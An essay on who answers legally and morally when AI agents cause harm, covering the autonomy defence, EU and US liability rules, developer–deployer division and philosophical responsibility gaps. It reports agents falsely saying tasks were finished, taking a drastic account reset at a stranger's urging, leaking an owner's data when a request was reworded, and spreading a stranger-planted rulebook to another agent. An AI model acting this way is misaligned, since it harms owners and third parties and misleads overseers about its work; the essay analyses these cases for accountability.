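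No court can yet apply the employer's rule to an AI agent in quite this way. A court or legislature would first have to let juries assess the agent's conduct as if it were an employee's.

### How far the law rejects the autonomy defence

The autonomy defence is the argument that a firm is not liable because its AI system acted on its own. Courts, legislators and regulators have responded to it differently, and none has fully adopted the comparison between AI systems and employees.

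In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

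The decision prevents a firm from disowning information on its website by blaming the software that produced it. But the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it did not have to decide what happens when a firm has been careful. The case also did not involve an agent that took actions such as deleting files. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. The tribunal's reasoning is closer to the component view, since it treated the chatbot as part of the website and not as a member of staff.

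Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law creates no new liability, so a customer suing B for negligence in California would still have to prove that B had been careless.

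B could not say that the agent deleted the folder on its own, but it could make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would interpret "old" as "unopened for two years". *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about American negligence law, argues that courts should not excuse developers merely because the exact route to a harm was new, complex or obscure. The same reasoning seems to apply to B, which only needed to foresee that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong one.

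British regulators have relied on existing law. On 30 October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) sets out how existing law and regulation apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the same regulators told ministers what they expect of firms that bring these products to market, in the *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (DRCF, 2026).

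A statement of this kind can forbid only what the law already forbids. It confirms that existing rules still apply when firms offer a personal agent. Unlike AB 316, it does not abolish a legal defence, and it cannot settle who compensates whom after an accident. B's office agent may not count as a personal agent, because it works for a business.

### Objections to borrowing from employment law

Defenders of the component view can object that a court need not pretend software did something wrong in order to hold somebody else liable. If the customer sues B directly for setting up the agent badly, the court doesn't have to decide whether the agent was acting within the scope of its job or what a reasonable agent would have done. The pretence also encourages people to describe the model as a member of staff, which DeBardeleben warns against. Ayres and Balkin are closer to this position than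 their title suggests, because they say that AI programs "are not the responsible actors" and that the law should hold the people behind them responsible.

A jury that regarded the office agent as part of B's system would presumably have given B 64% of the blame from the start, and the court would have had no shares to add together. The employer's rule makes a difference when jurors see the agent as a separate party.

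It also makes a difference when B was careful and the agent still did something no sensible clerk would do. Strict liability would cover that case too, without an imaginary wrongdoer, but it could go too far. Suppose the customer had confirmed in writing that B could delete the folder, but had named the wrong folder by mistake. Under the broadest form of strict liability, B might have to pay even though the agent did what a good clerk would have done. A rule based on the agent's conduct would protect B here, which is perhaps the best reason to accept the pretence.

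DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry also weakens the comparison with employees. An employer that pays for a clerk's mistake can pressure the clerk, whereas B can only change how the agent works or ask A to do so.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who hold the functional view, object to analogies in which technology carries out somebody else's decisions. Making an employer answer for everything an agent does could hide how much discretion the agent had. It would also help the customer only after the deletion, whereas the duty they propose for deployers might have given the customer a chance to object first.

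It can also be hard to identify the employer. A clerk usually works for one firm at a time, but A may be able to update the model inside the office agent while B gives the agent its work. An agent whose owner has died, the case that worries Leibo and colleagues, might have no employer. For ordinary agents, B is the closest match to an employer, but a rule that assigned the agent's whole share of responsibility to B could hold A too little responsible if the model was defective. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

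## How responsibility divides between developer and deployer

On the component view, the deployer is responsible because it has control. Firm B controlled the office agent's permissions, but it did not train the model and had no obvious way to find out beforehand that the model would treat unopened folders as old. If responsibility follows from control, Firm A bears some of it too, because it also had some control.

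### What each firm in the chain can see

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which one or more integrators between the developer and the deployer adapt the model for a particular trade, such as banking. They call the integrator the "deployer" and the deployer the "user". B was its own integrator. The chain ends with a recipient, like B's customer, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. Microsoft, which does business at several points along such chains, funded the research.

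The developer knows the model's limitations and many of the ways it fails, but not what its customers will do with it. Integrators know the trade in which the system will be used, though they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The deployer knows its own work best, including which mistakes would do harm, but may not know about failures the developer found in testing. Reed and colleagues conclude that no party has a complete picture of the system or controls the whole chain from development to deployment.

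They give three reasons why a warning may not reach the deployer. Firms keep what they know confidential. A firm may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of choices and appear only when somebody uses the system. The last is the hardest to deal with. In a hypothetical case, A trained its model not to interrupt people with needless questions, because customers had complained about them. Another firm sold B the software that connects the model to the shared drive, and its delete command is permanent because most buyers keep backups. B then granted permission to delete. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they led to the loss of the only copy of a record.

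B could have asked for a contract that required A to disclose known failures. Reed and colleagues doubt that this would work well, partly because of confidentiality and partly because B would have to know what to ask for. Before the loss, B might not have thought to ask whether the model assumed that nobody needs unopened files.

Regulators mostly pursue the deployer. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

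That seems right. A restaurant doesn't know how its supplier washed the lettuce, but it still answers to a customer with food poisoning, and can then claim against the supplier. Reed and colleagues would also keep the deployer mainly responsible, and would hold the others responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The supply chain is therefore consistent with DeBardeleben's claim that the deployer owns the deployment, but it shows that this ownership is a poor reason to excuse everyone else.

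### Five grounds for dividing responsibility

People who argue about how to divide responsibility usually rely on one of five grounds, often without saying which.

| Ground | Who it picks out for the lost records | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the agent's behaviour | A, through training, and B, through instructions and tools | Neither wrote a rule about old folders |
| Knowing how it could fail | A for the model, B for the records | Neither had both pieces of knowledge |
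| Granting permissions | B | A sold a model designed to use them |
| Preventing the harm most cheaply | B for this customer, perhaps A for everyone's customers | The answer depends on how many firms use the model |
| Being able to pay | Whichever firm has more money | Having money is not a fault |

**Shaping.** In *Agents of Chaos*, the model's supplier shaped an agent's behaviour through training, and the agent's owner shaped it through instruction files, permissions and settings. The agents could also rewrite their own instruction files during a conversation. An agent's conduct might therefore depend partly on what a stranger told it days earlier, so without good records it is hard to divide responsibility according to who shaped the behaviour.

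A developer that knows about a failure and doesn't disclose it is an obvious candidate for blame. *Agentic AI Part II*, a blog post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts claims that vendors failed to warn deployers about the foreseeable risks of letting an agent operate alone. If developer A's tests had shown its model deleting files without looking for copies, and A hadn't warned deployer B, B would have a good claim of this kind.

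But a rule that depends on what a firm actually knew can reward firms for staying ignorant, as negligence law can. Reed and colleagues add that evidence from monitoring under one law can also reveal breaches of others. If a bank's monitoring for its financial regulator finds bias, for example, the same finding may show a breach of data protection law and of the EU's AI Act.

Deployers are also often unaware of problems with their systems. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analysed 480 incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%), while outsiders identified the rest. The true share detected internally is probably higher, because public databases miss the problems that firms catch and fix quietly. Still, a deployer that says it didn't know what its system was doing may well be telling the truth, so it is more useful to ask whether it should have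 known.

**Permissions.** The permission to delete is the strongest ground for holding B responsible, because it allowed a misread instruction to cause a loss. This ground is weaker when a product arrives with every permission switched on. OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, by default gives an agent on a personal computer access to all the files, credentials and services there. An owner who keeps that default has granted the permission only by not removing it.

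The position paper *AI Agents & Liability* treats who is best able to prevent harms and what counts as reasonable care as the two central questions for the law. Lawyers call the party who could avoid a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Making that party pay for the harm should reduce accidents without wasting money on precautions.

Which party can prevent the harm more cheaply depends on whether one counts a single deployer or all of them. If 1,000 firms use A's model in office agents, and each could add an approval step for $200, they would spend $200,000 in total. If A could spend $50,000 to train the model to ask before any permanent deletion, prevention by A would be cheaper overall, even though B could have protected its own customer for $200. But if A's training worked only some of the time, the firms would still need their approval steps, and the total would rise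 to $250,000.

A firm's wealth is a reason to make it buy insurance or to let victims collect from it first. Wealth isn't evidence of whether the firm did anything wrong, so it should be considered last.

For the deleted folder, most of these grounds favour holding B mainly responsible. The balance would shift towards A if the employee had told the agent to back everything up first and the agent had wrongly reported that the backup was complete. B would then have taken a sensible precaution that failed because of a fault in the model, which A was better placed to find. *Agents of Chaos* describes several similar cases, in which agents reported that tasks were finished when the state of the system contradicted them.

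### The case for limiting developers' liability

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. Like Rossini, Weil (2026) finds gaps in the law. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, he proposes three changes to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct.

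Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay from early 2025, gives one reason why developers are hard to hold liable, although Ball himself worries that they will be held liable too easily. It describes an implicit "liability wall" around American software. Most tort law developed around physical harm, and courts have struggled to say what reasonable care means for a software developer. Developers also sell their products as is, under contracts in which the buyer accepts that the developer owes nothing if the product fails. Such a contract would block the kind of claim that the restaurant in the earlier comparison can make against its supplier.

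Ball thinks this protection from liability has been good for innovation and expects AI to end it. Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts all had some protection from liability, and Ball fears that unrestricted lawsuits could stop the software industry's growth. But Ball's examples are selective. Cars and aircraft also improved enormously while their makers were paying damages for crashes, and the lawsuits may have been part of the reason.

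But Ball is not sure that this separation between developer and deployer responsibility should remain for AI, and asks whether a small business with no technical expertise should bear all these risks. One compromise would protect developers from lawsuits if they accepted a central regulator. Another would protect developers that followed agreed industry practices. A developer with a better idea could ignore those practices, but would have to defend its choice in court if sued.

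Ball's more unusual proposal is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A developer might offer a florist generous compensation if the agent fails, and a hospital much less. In return for taking part, developers would get protection from tort claims. Ball would not apply this to catastrophes, and doubts that liability does much to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

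The most important objection comes from a commenter on the essay, who points out that the hard cases involve a careless developer and an injured person who have no contract with each other. B's customer is in this position. Ball's contracts could include money for third parties, but the customer would not be at the negotiation, and both A and B would save money by setting the amount low. Legislators could require a minimum. Without one, contracts can reasonably divide a loss between A and B but are a bad way to decide what they owe the customer.

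Herbosch's worry about products whose benefits go largely to outsiders also applies to future benefits. An article in Lawfare gives the example of fewer road accidents, which developers can't charge today's buyers for. This is a reason to limit total liability, but not to shift it to the deployer, which may not be able to charge for those benefits either.

### How current law divides it

When one company is both developer and deployer, a court does not have to divide responsibility between the two roles. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google could not avoid liability by saying that users can check the facts for themselves. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". California's suit against OpenAI also concerns a company running its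 own models.

**The EU's AI Act** sets separate duties for developers and deployers. The provider of a general-purpose model must document its training and testing and pass information on to firms that build on it. That information is general. According to Reed and colleagues, a developer has to document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, look after the quality of the input data, keep logs, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system has become dangerous. Most of these duties require deployers to take care, not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

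Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose B had bought a finished office agent from A and then started using it to rank job applicants. B would become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties to test and document it. A would stop being the provider of that particular system, but would normally still have to cooperate and share information.

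This is fair to A, which sold a filing assistant, not a recruiting tool. It works less well for getting the system tested, because B would have to document a model it can't see inside. The rule assigns responsibility to the company that knows how the system is used, but that company needs A's cooperation to learn about the model.

**The EU's Product Liability Directive** covers compensation, which the AI Act largely leaves to other laws. The new version imposes strict liability for AI products from 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer. So A could be liable for the model, and B for the agent it built.

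The directive also helps with the problem that nobody outside A can examine the model. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A private customer who lost family papers might recover the cost of restoring them, but a company that lost records it needed for its business could recover nothing under the directive. This is a large gap for office and coding agents, which mostly work on business data.

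American law relies on state statutes and court decisions. Colorado's 2026 AI law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, meaning each firm's share of the blame. A court can therefore consider several grounds at once, but someone still has to convert them into percentages.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination when employers use its software to screen applicants. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed over to it a traditional part of hiring, rejecting applicants. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a representative,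 and it refers to the company, not the software.

The ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations were enough for the case to proceed, and did not find that anyone had discriminated. Its reasoning still matters for firms that sell agents. A vendor whose software mechanically applies an employer's criteria can argue that it only supplied a tool, but that argument is harder to make as the software takes over more of the decision. Firm A would be in a stronger position than Workday, because it sold a general model and B decided to use it on the files.

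### When one of the firms cannot pay

Percentages of fault matter most when one of the parties at fault is insolvent. Suppose a court values the lost records at $100,000 and finds A 60% at fault and B 40%, but B has no assets left.

Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the customer collects $60,000 from A and loses the other $40,000 because B is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole sum from either firm, so A pays $100,000. A then has a right to recover $40,000 from B, but that right is worth nothing. The table also shows what would happen if A were insolvent instead.

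| Who can pay | Customer collects under several liability | Customer collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only A (60% at fault) | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Only B (40% at fault) | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The two rules therefore give the customer the same amount unless a firm fails, and differ only in who carries the risk of that failure. A is better able than the customer to manage that risk, since it can check the finances of the firms it sells to or require them to have insurance. The customer chose to do business with B, but probably did not know that B was letting an AI agent delete things.

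Joint and several liability can also be harsh. If A had been only 5% at fault, its fair share would be $5,000, but it could still have to pay the full $100,000. Developers that expect this may refuse to sell to small or new businesses, or charge them much more.

Some places compromise with a threshold, like the 60% in Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act. Where that threshold applies, A would owe $100,000 if the jury put its fault at 60%, but $59,000 if the jury put it at 59%. No jury can measure fault precisely enough to distinguish the two. The European directive has no such threshold, and firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable to the victim.

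### When a stranger gives the instruction

In the cases so far, the person who typed the instruction worked for B. In *Agents of Chaos*, people who did not own an agent could also talk to it, as strangers can with an agent that reads email. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Later the researcher asked Ash to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for that. Under pressure, it proposed resetting the whole email account instead, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash wiped its own email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. The reset did not affect the online mailbox, so the email with the password was still there.

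The study names five parties that could be blamed: the stranger, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the OpenClaw framework, and the supplier of the model.

The stranger understood that the step was drastic and approved it on somebody else's system, which would be a good reason to blame a person who did the same outside an experiment. The research team chose to give the agents unrestricted command-line access and no limits on their tools, so the permission was the deployer's choice and not just a default of the framework.

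The model supplier's share is harder to judge. Ash failed to identify whose instructions it should follow, which the study argues is a structural problem. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's requests and the contents of an email as a single stream of text, and has no reliable way to verify who wrote which part. If no developer can yet sell a model that can verify this reliably, it seems unfair to blame one for the failure unless it hid the problem. A deployer that knows about this limitation should put the check outside the model, for example by making the email software refuse a reset unless the owner confirms it.

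Another case in the study puts more of the responsibility on the developer. An agent refused to give a stranger a social security number from its owner's email. When the stranger asked it to forward the whole email instead, it sent everything, including the number and bank details. An owner who had tested the agent with the direct question would have been reassured. The developer had a much better chance of knowing that the refusal depended on how the request was worded.

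### When agents from different firms work together

Agents can also pass work to other firms' agents. Anita Srinivasan, then a graduate law student at Berkeley, argued in a June 2026 blog post that the law has so far assumed a single agent with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. In newer systems, a coordinating agent splits a request into parts and picks specialist agents to do them, often from different companies, so no person chooses the combination.

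The employee asked B's office agent to "clear out" files. Suppose that agent then told a storage agent from Firm C to "remove inactive files", and C's agent told a third agent, from Firm D, to "delete these permanently". A vague request to tidy up would have become an order to delete files permanently, even though each agent acted on a fair reading of the message it received.

Srinivasan thinks that three legal doctrines struggle with this:

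- The rules for component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Here the coordinating agent chose them while it was working, so it is unclear whether its developer counts as the assembler.
- The employer's rule requires somebody who authorised the work, and B may not even know that D's agent was involved.
- A court can divide a loss among several wrongdoers only if it can tell what each one contributed, and most such systems don't record what agents told each other.

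She also objects that California's AB 316 doesn't specify which of the companies loses the autonomy defence. That seems mistaken, because the statute takes the defence away from all of them. It does leave open how to divide liability among them.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. These proposals are sensible. The log would show exactly where "clear out" became "delete permanently", but a court would still need a rule to decide whether C's agent was wrong to rephrase the request or D's agent was wrong to act on it without asking.

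She offers three options: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. With the presumption, the customer would know whom to sue, but it may place responsibility on the wrong firm. If B could have restricted its agent to a list of approved partners and chose not to, B is more plausibly the assembler than A. If A's product offered no such list, the presumption against A seems right.

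One agent can also influence another without handing over a task. In *Agents of Chaos*, a stranger persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that the stranger could keep editing. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had done damage by following those rules, its owner would have faced an attacker who had never contacted the owner or the agent.

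### Who held each role in recorded incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest relevant dataset. It covers 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and identifies the provider and deployer of each system, using the AI Act's definitions. It also compares the incidents with what the companies had told investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the incident.

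Companies that only provided the AI system had warned investors about the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. These warnings can omit risks specific to AI, whose behaviour a provider can change without telling the deployer.

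This fits the claim that the firms that make a system hold most of the knowledge about how it fails. The evidence is indirect, because companies write these filings for investors, to whom a small accident at a huge company may not matter. Particular companies may also account for some of the difference. Tesla, which makes the driver-assistance systems it was warning about, had disclosed the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents. But a company that has named a risk in a filing will find it hard to say later that nobody could have foreseen it, and on these figures deployers are the least likely to have named the risk.

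The study also shows that the deployer can be hard to identify. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models label a sample of incidents independently, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Over three runs, agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. In one incident, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. One of the public databases lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

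Sometimes there is no deployer. When Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die in 2024, the student was using it privately, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use. A rule that always made the deployer responsible would leave nobody responsible for that message, unless it also covered Google as the company running the service.

Including component suppliers, such as the developer of a model inside another firm's product, added only 53 incidents. That number probably understates the part that models play, because the comparison covers only companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It leaves out OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any of those companies except Google's owner, Alphabet. It also leaves out Anthropic, whose model was inside the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

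## Whether autonomous behaviour leaves harm that no one answers for

Rules for dividing responsibility between Firm A and Firm B are useful only if at least one of them is responsible. Suppose again that B took every reasonable precaution and its backup failed, but that A and the employee were also careful. A told B about the failures it found in testing, and the employee named the folders she meant, but the agent still deleted one it should have kept. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which some responsibility seems due but no one meets the conditions for bearing it.

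### The argument for gaps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who build and deploy a system that learns may lack both control and foresight over a particular thing it does.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such systems do.

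Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He thinks an operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its operator by setting out what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. But no manual can set out what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

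One of his examples is a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gained on Mars. In another example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker of a system that learns by trial and error cannot remove all its errors without stopping it from learning.

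This fits some AI agents better than others. The model inside the office agent does not change while B uses it, so A could at least test the same model B would run. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instruction files, so they are closer to the Mars vehicle.

Matthias also argues that people often cannot supervise such machines. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is useful because no pathologist is nearby, so it makes no sense to require a pathologist to check it. B, however, had staff who could have looked at a list of folders. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Most replies to his argument build on a concession of this kind.

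Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, supports the second and third premises by ruling out the candidates for responsibility one at a time. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for a threat, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If so, responsibility passes to whoever sent it out anyway. An autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

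The commanding officer took a risk, like an officer who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.

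Sparrow thinks that a thing can be responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. If we punished the aircraft and it turned out to be innocent, we would have to be able to feel that we had wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and its army would have to care about its death as much as a human soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

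He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but who are too young to be held responsible for them. He also holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

By Sparrow's reasoning, B's responsibility depends on whether the agent is autonomous or only unpredictable. Sparrow leaves it "somewhat mysterious" in what sense the machine could have chosen otherwise, and says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery. An office agent may be harder to predict than a shell, but that alone does not make it like a child soldier. Someone would have to show that its choices are its own in the way that a child's are. Medsker and Virmani, who deny that current AI systems have Kant's kind of autonomy, would say that nobody can show this. If they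 are right, B is in the same position as the artillery officer and is therefore responsible.

Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in 2015. It said that commanders and operators would be directly responsible for a fully autonomous weapon's wrongful acts only in the rare cases where they had specifically intended to commit crimes with it, and that programmers and manufacturers might not foresee those acts. The argument is strong for crimes that require intent, but it does not show that nobody would owe the victims compensation.

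### Which kind of responsibility goes missing

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. He thinks the law can fill gaps in compensation fairly easily, by making one party pay for another's acts, by dropping the need to prove fault, or by using an insurance fund. In his view, people's wish to see a wrongdoer punished is harder to satisfy.

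His argument is partly psychological. When somebody suffers harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and they will punish rule-breakers even when the punisher ends up worse off. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers will rarely deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. When the makers bear some blame, it will be spread across a large team, and no member will deserve the punishment that a human culprit would.

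Danaher concedes that his retribution gap need not worry a strict believer in deserved punishment, since nobody who deserves to suffer is escaping. The gap arises because people want someone punished when nobody deserves it. It would exist even if philosophers agreed that nobody had done wrong, because the victim's family might still want someone to blame.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem further, into four gaps, which the table applies to the office agent.

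| Gap | The responsibility it concerns | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled | Nobody at A or B could have predicted or prevented the deletion |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | The employee cannot tell the customer why the folder went |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain itself to a public forum | B is a benefits office, and the contractor that built its agent will not say how it works |
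| Active responsibility | Knowing and carrying out one's duty to prevent harm | A's engineers think that safe deletion is B's concern, and B's managers think it is A's |

Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about culpability, and Danaher about the punishment that would follow from it. The two accountability gaps can exist even when it is obvious who is to blame. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to explain the diagnosis to her patient, whether or not it is correct. In public offices, discretion has moved from officials who met the public to programmers and data analysts, whom the public cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors that could not or would not explain errors in the welfare systems they had built for some American states.

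Unlike the other three gaps, the gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong. An ordinary remedy is to tell people what their job is and give them the training and time to do it. In an office, this gap is probably the most common of the four.

### Answering for a risk

The usual reply to the first two premises is that people can control a risk without controlling how it turns out. An officer who orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not decide which targets it attacks. But the drone can attack targets only if she gives the order, so she can answer for that risk. Similarly, B did not choose the folder, but its agent could not have deleted anything if B had not deployed it.

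Suppose tests show that the agent wrongly deletes something once in every 1,000 clean-ups, and B's staff order 500 clean-ups a year. The chance of a year without a wrong deletion is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so B faces about a 39% chance of at least one in the first year and 63% over two years. B could therefore have worked out that the agent would probably delete a folder wrongly before long, even though nobody could have predicted which one.

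Matthias argues that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But people are often held responsible for statistical risks. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone even though he did not know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone. An employer can be liable for a courier's carelessness without having foreseen the accident.

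This shows that B can be responsible for taking the risk, but not that B was wrong to take it. If B accepted a 39% chance of destroying records that had no second copy, it was careless. If it used backups to reduce the chance to one in a million and the loss happened anyway, it did what anyone could reasonably ask. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either a harm is blameless or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for it. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

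A defender of responsibility gaps can answer that the deletion is unlike a flood. If a clerk had deleted the folder, she would have deserved blame, so some blame seems to be missing. But she would have deserved it because she failed in a duty to take care, and the agent has no such duty. When B replaced the clerk with an agent, it reduced the number of people who could do wrong. That may be a good reason to regret the replacement, as Bryson regretted the unstaffed railway station, but it does not leave any blame unassigned.

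Deciding which risks are acceptable is harder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat autonomous machines the same way, provided they fail as rarely as technology allows.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but think this answer nearly assumes its own conclusion. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. It may also encourage society to let technical experts set the standard. Those experts may sincerely believe that nobody is to blame because everyone did what experts expect, and the public may reasonably disagree. Partly for this reason, courts hearing medical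 negligence cases have become less willing to rely on professional opinion alone.

The careful version of B may be neither clearly innocent nor clearly at fault. Legislators and courts can fill this gap in the rules about care, but the gap does not excuse firms that knowingly took the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict what it would do. Miller argues that unpredictability does not necessarily make it wrong to use autonomous weapons if the conditions of use are restricted enough.

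One could also reject the third premise and hold the machine responsible. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls Sparrow's worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow thinks a subject of punishment must be able to suffer, whereas a system could be deterred by a penalty without that ability. But a penalty that only deters does not give the victims' relatives what Sparrow thinks they are owed.

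### Whether a gap would do any harm

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that the gap exists. Königs's *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) is optimistic for a different reason, arguing that there may be gaps but they need not be a problem. Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) replies that an unproblematic gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

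Champagne's reply is partly about the meaning of "responsibility gap". If the term means that responsibility is absent where it ought to be present, a gap is bad by definition. But Königs could then stop using the term for his harmless cases and keep the rest of his view. A more useful question is what would happen if nobody were to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect that people who can avoid blame will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that people will have no proper target for their anger. Danaher fears that people will blame someone who doesn't deserve it, or lose respect for a legal system that cannot identify a culprit. He also sees an opportunity, because people with no one to punish may become more interested in preventing the next accident.

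The first two effects are reasons for rules that make firms pay without proof of fault. Anger is harder to deal with. Danaher considers making a company's senior managers answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Everyone would know the rule in advance, which would make it fairer. But he also recalls General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for crimes committed by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Under a rule that strict, there would always be someone to punish, but some of those punished would not deserve it.

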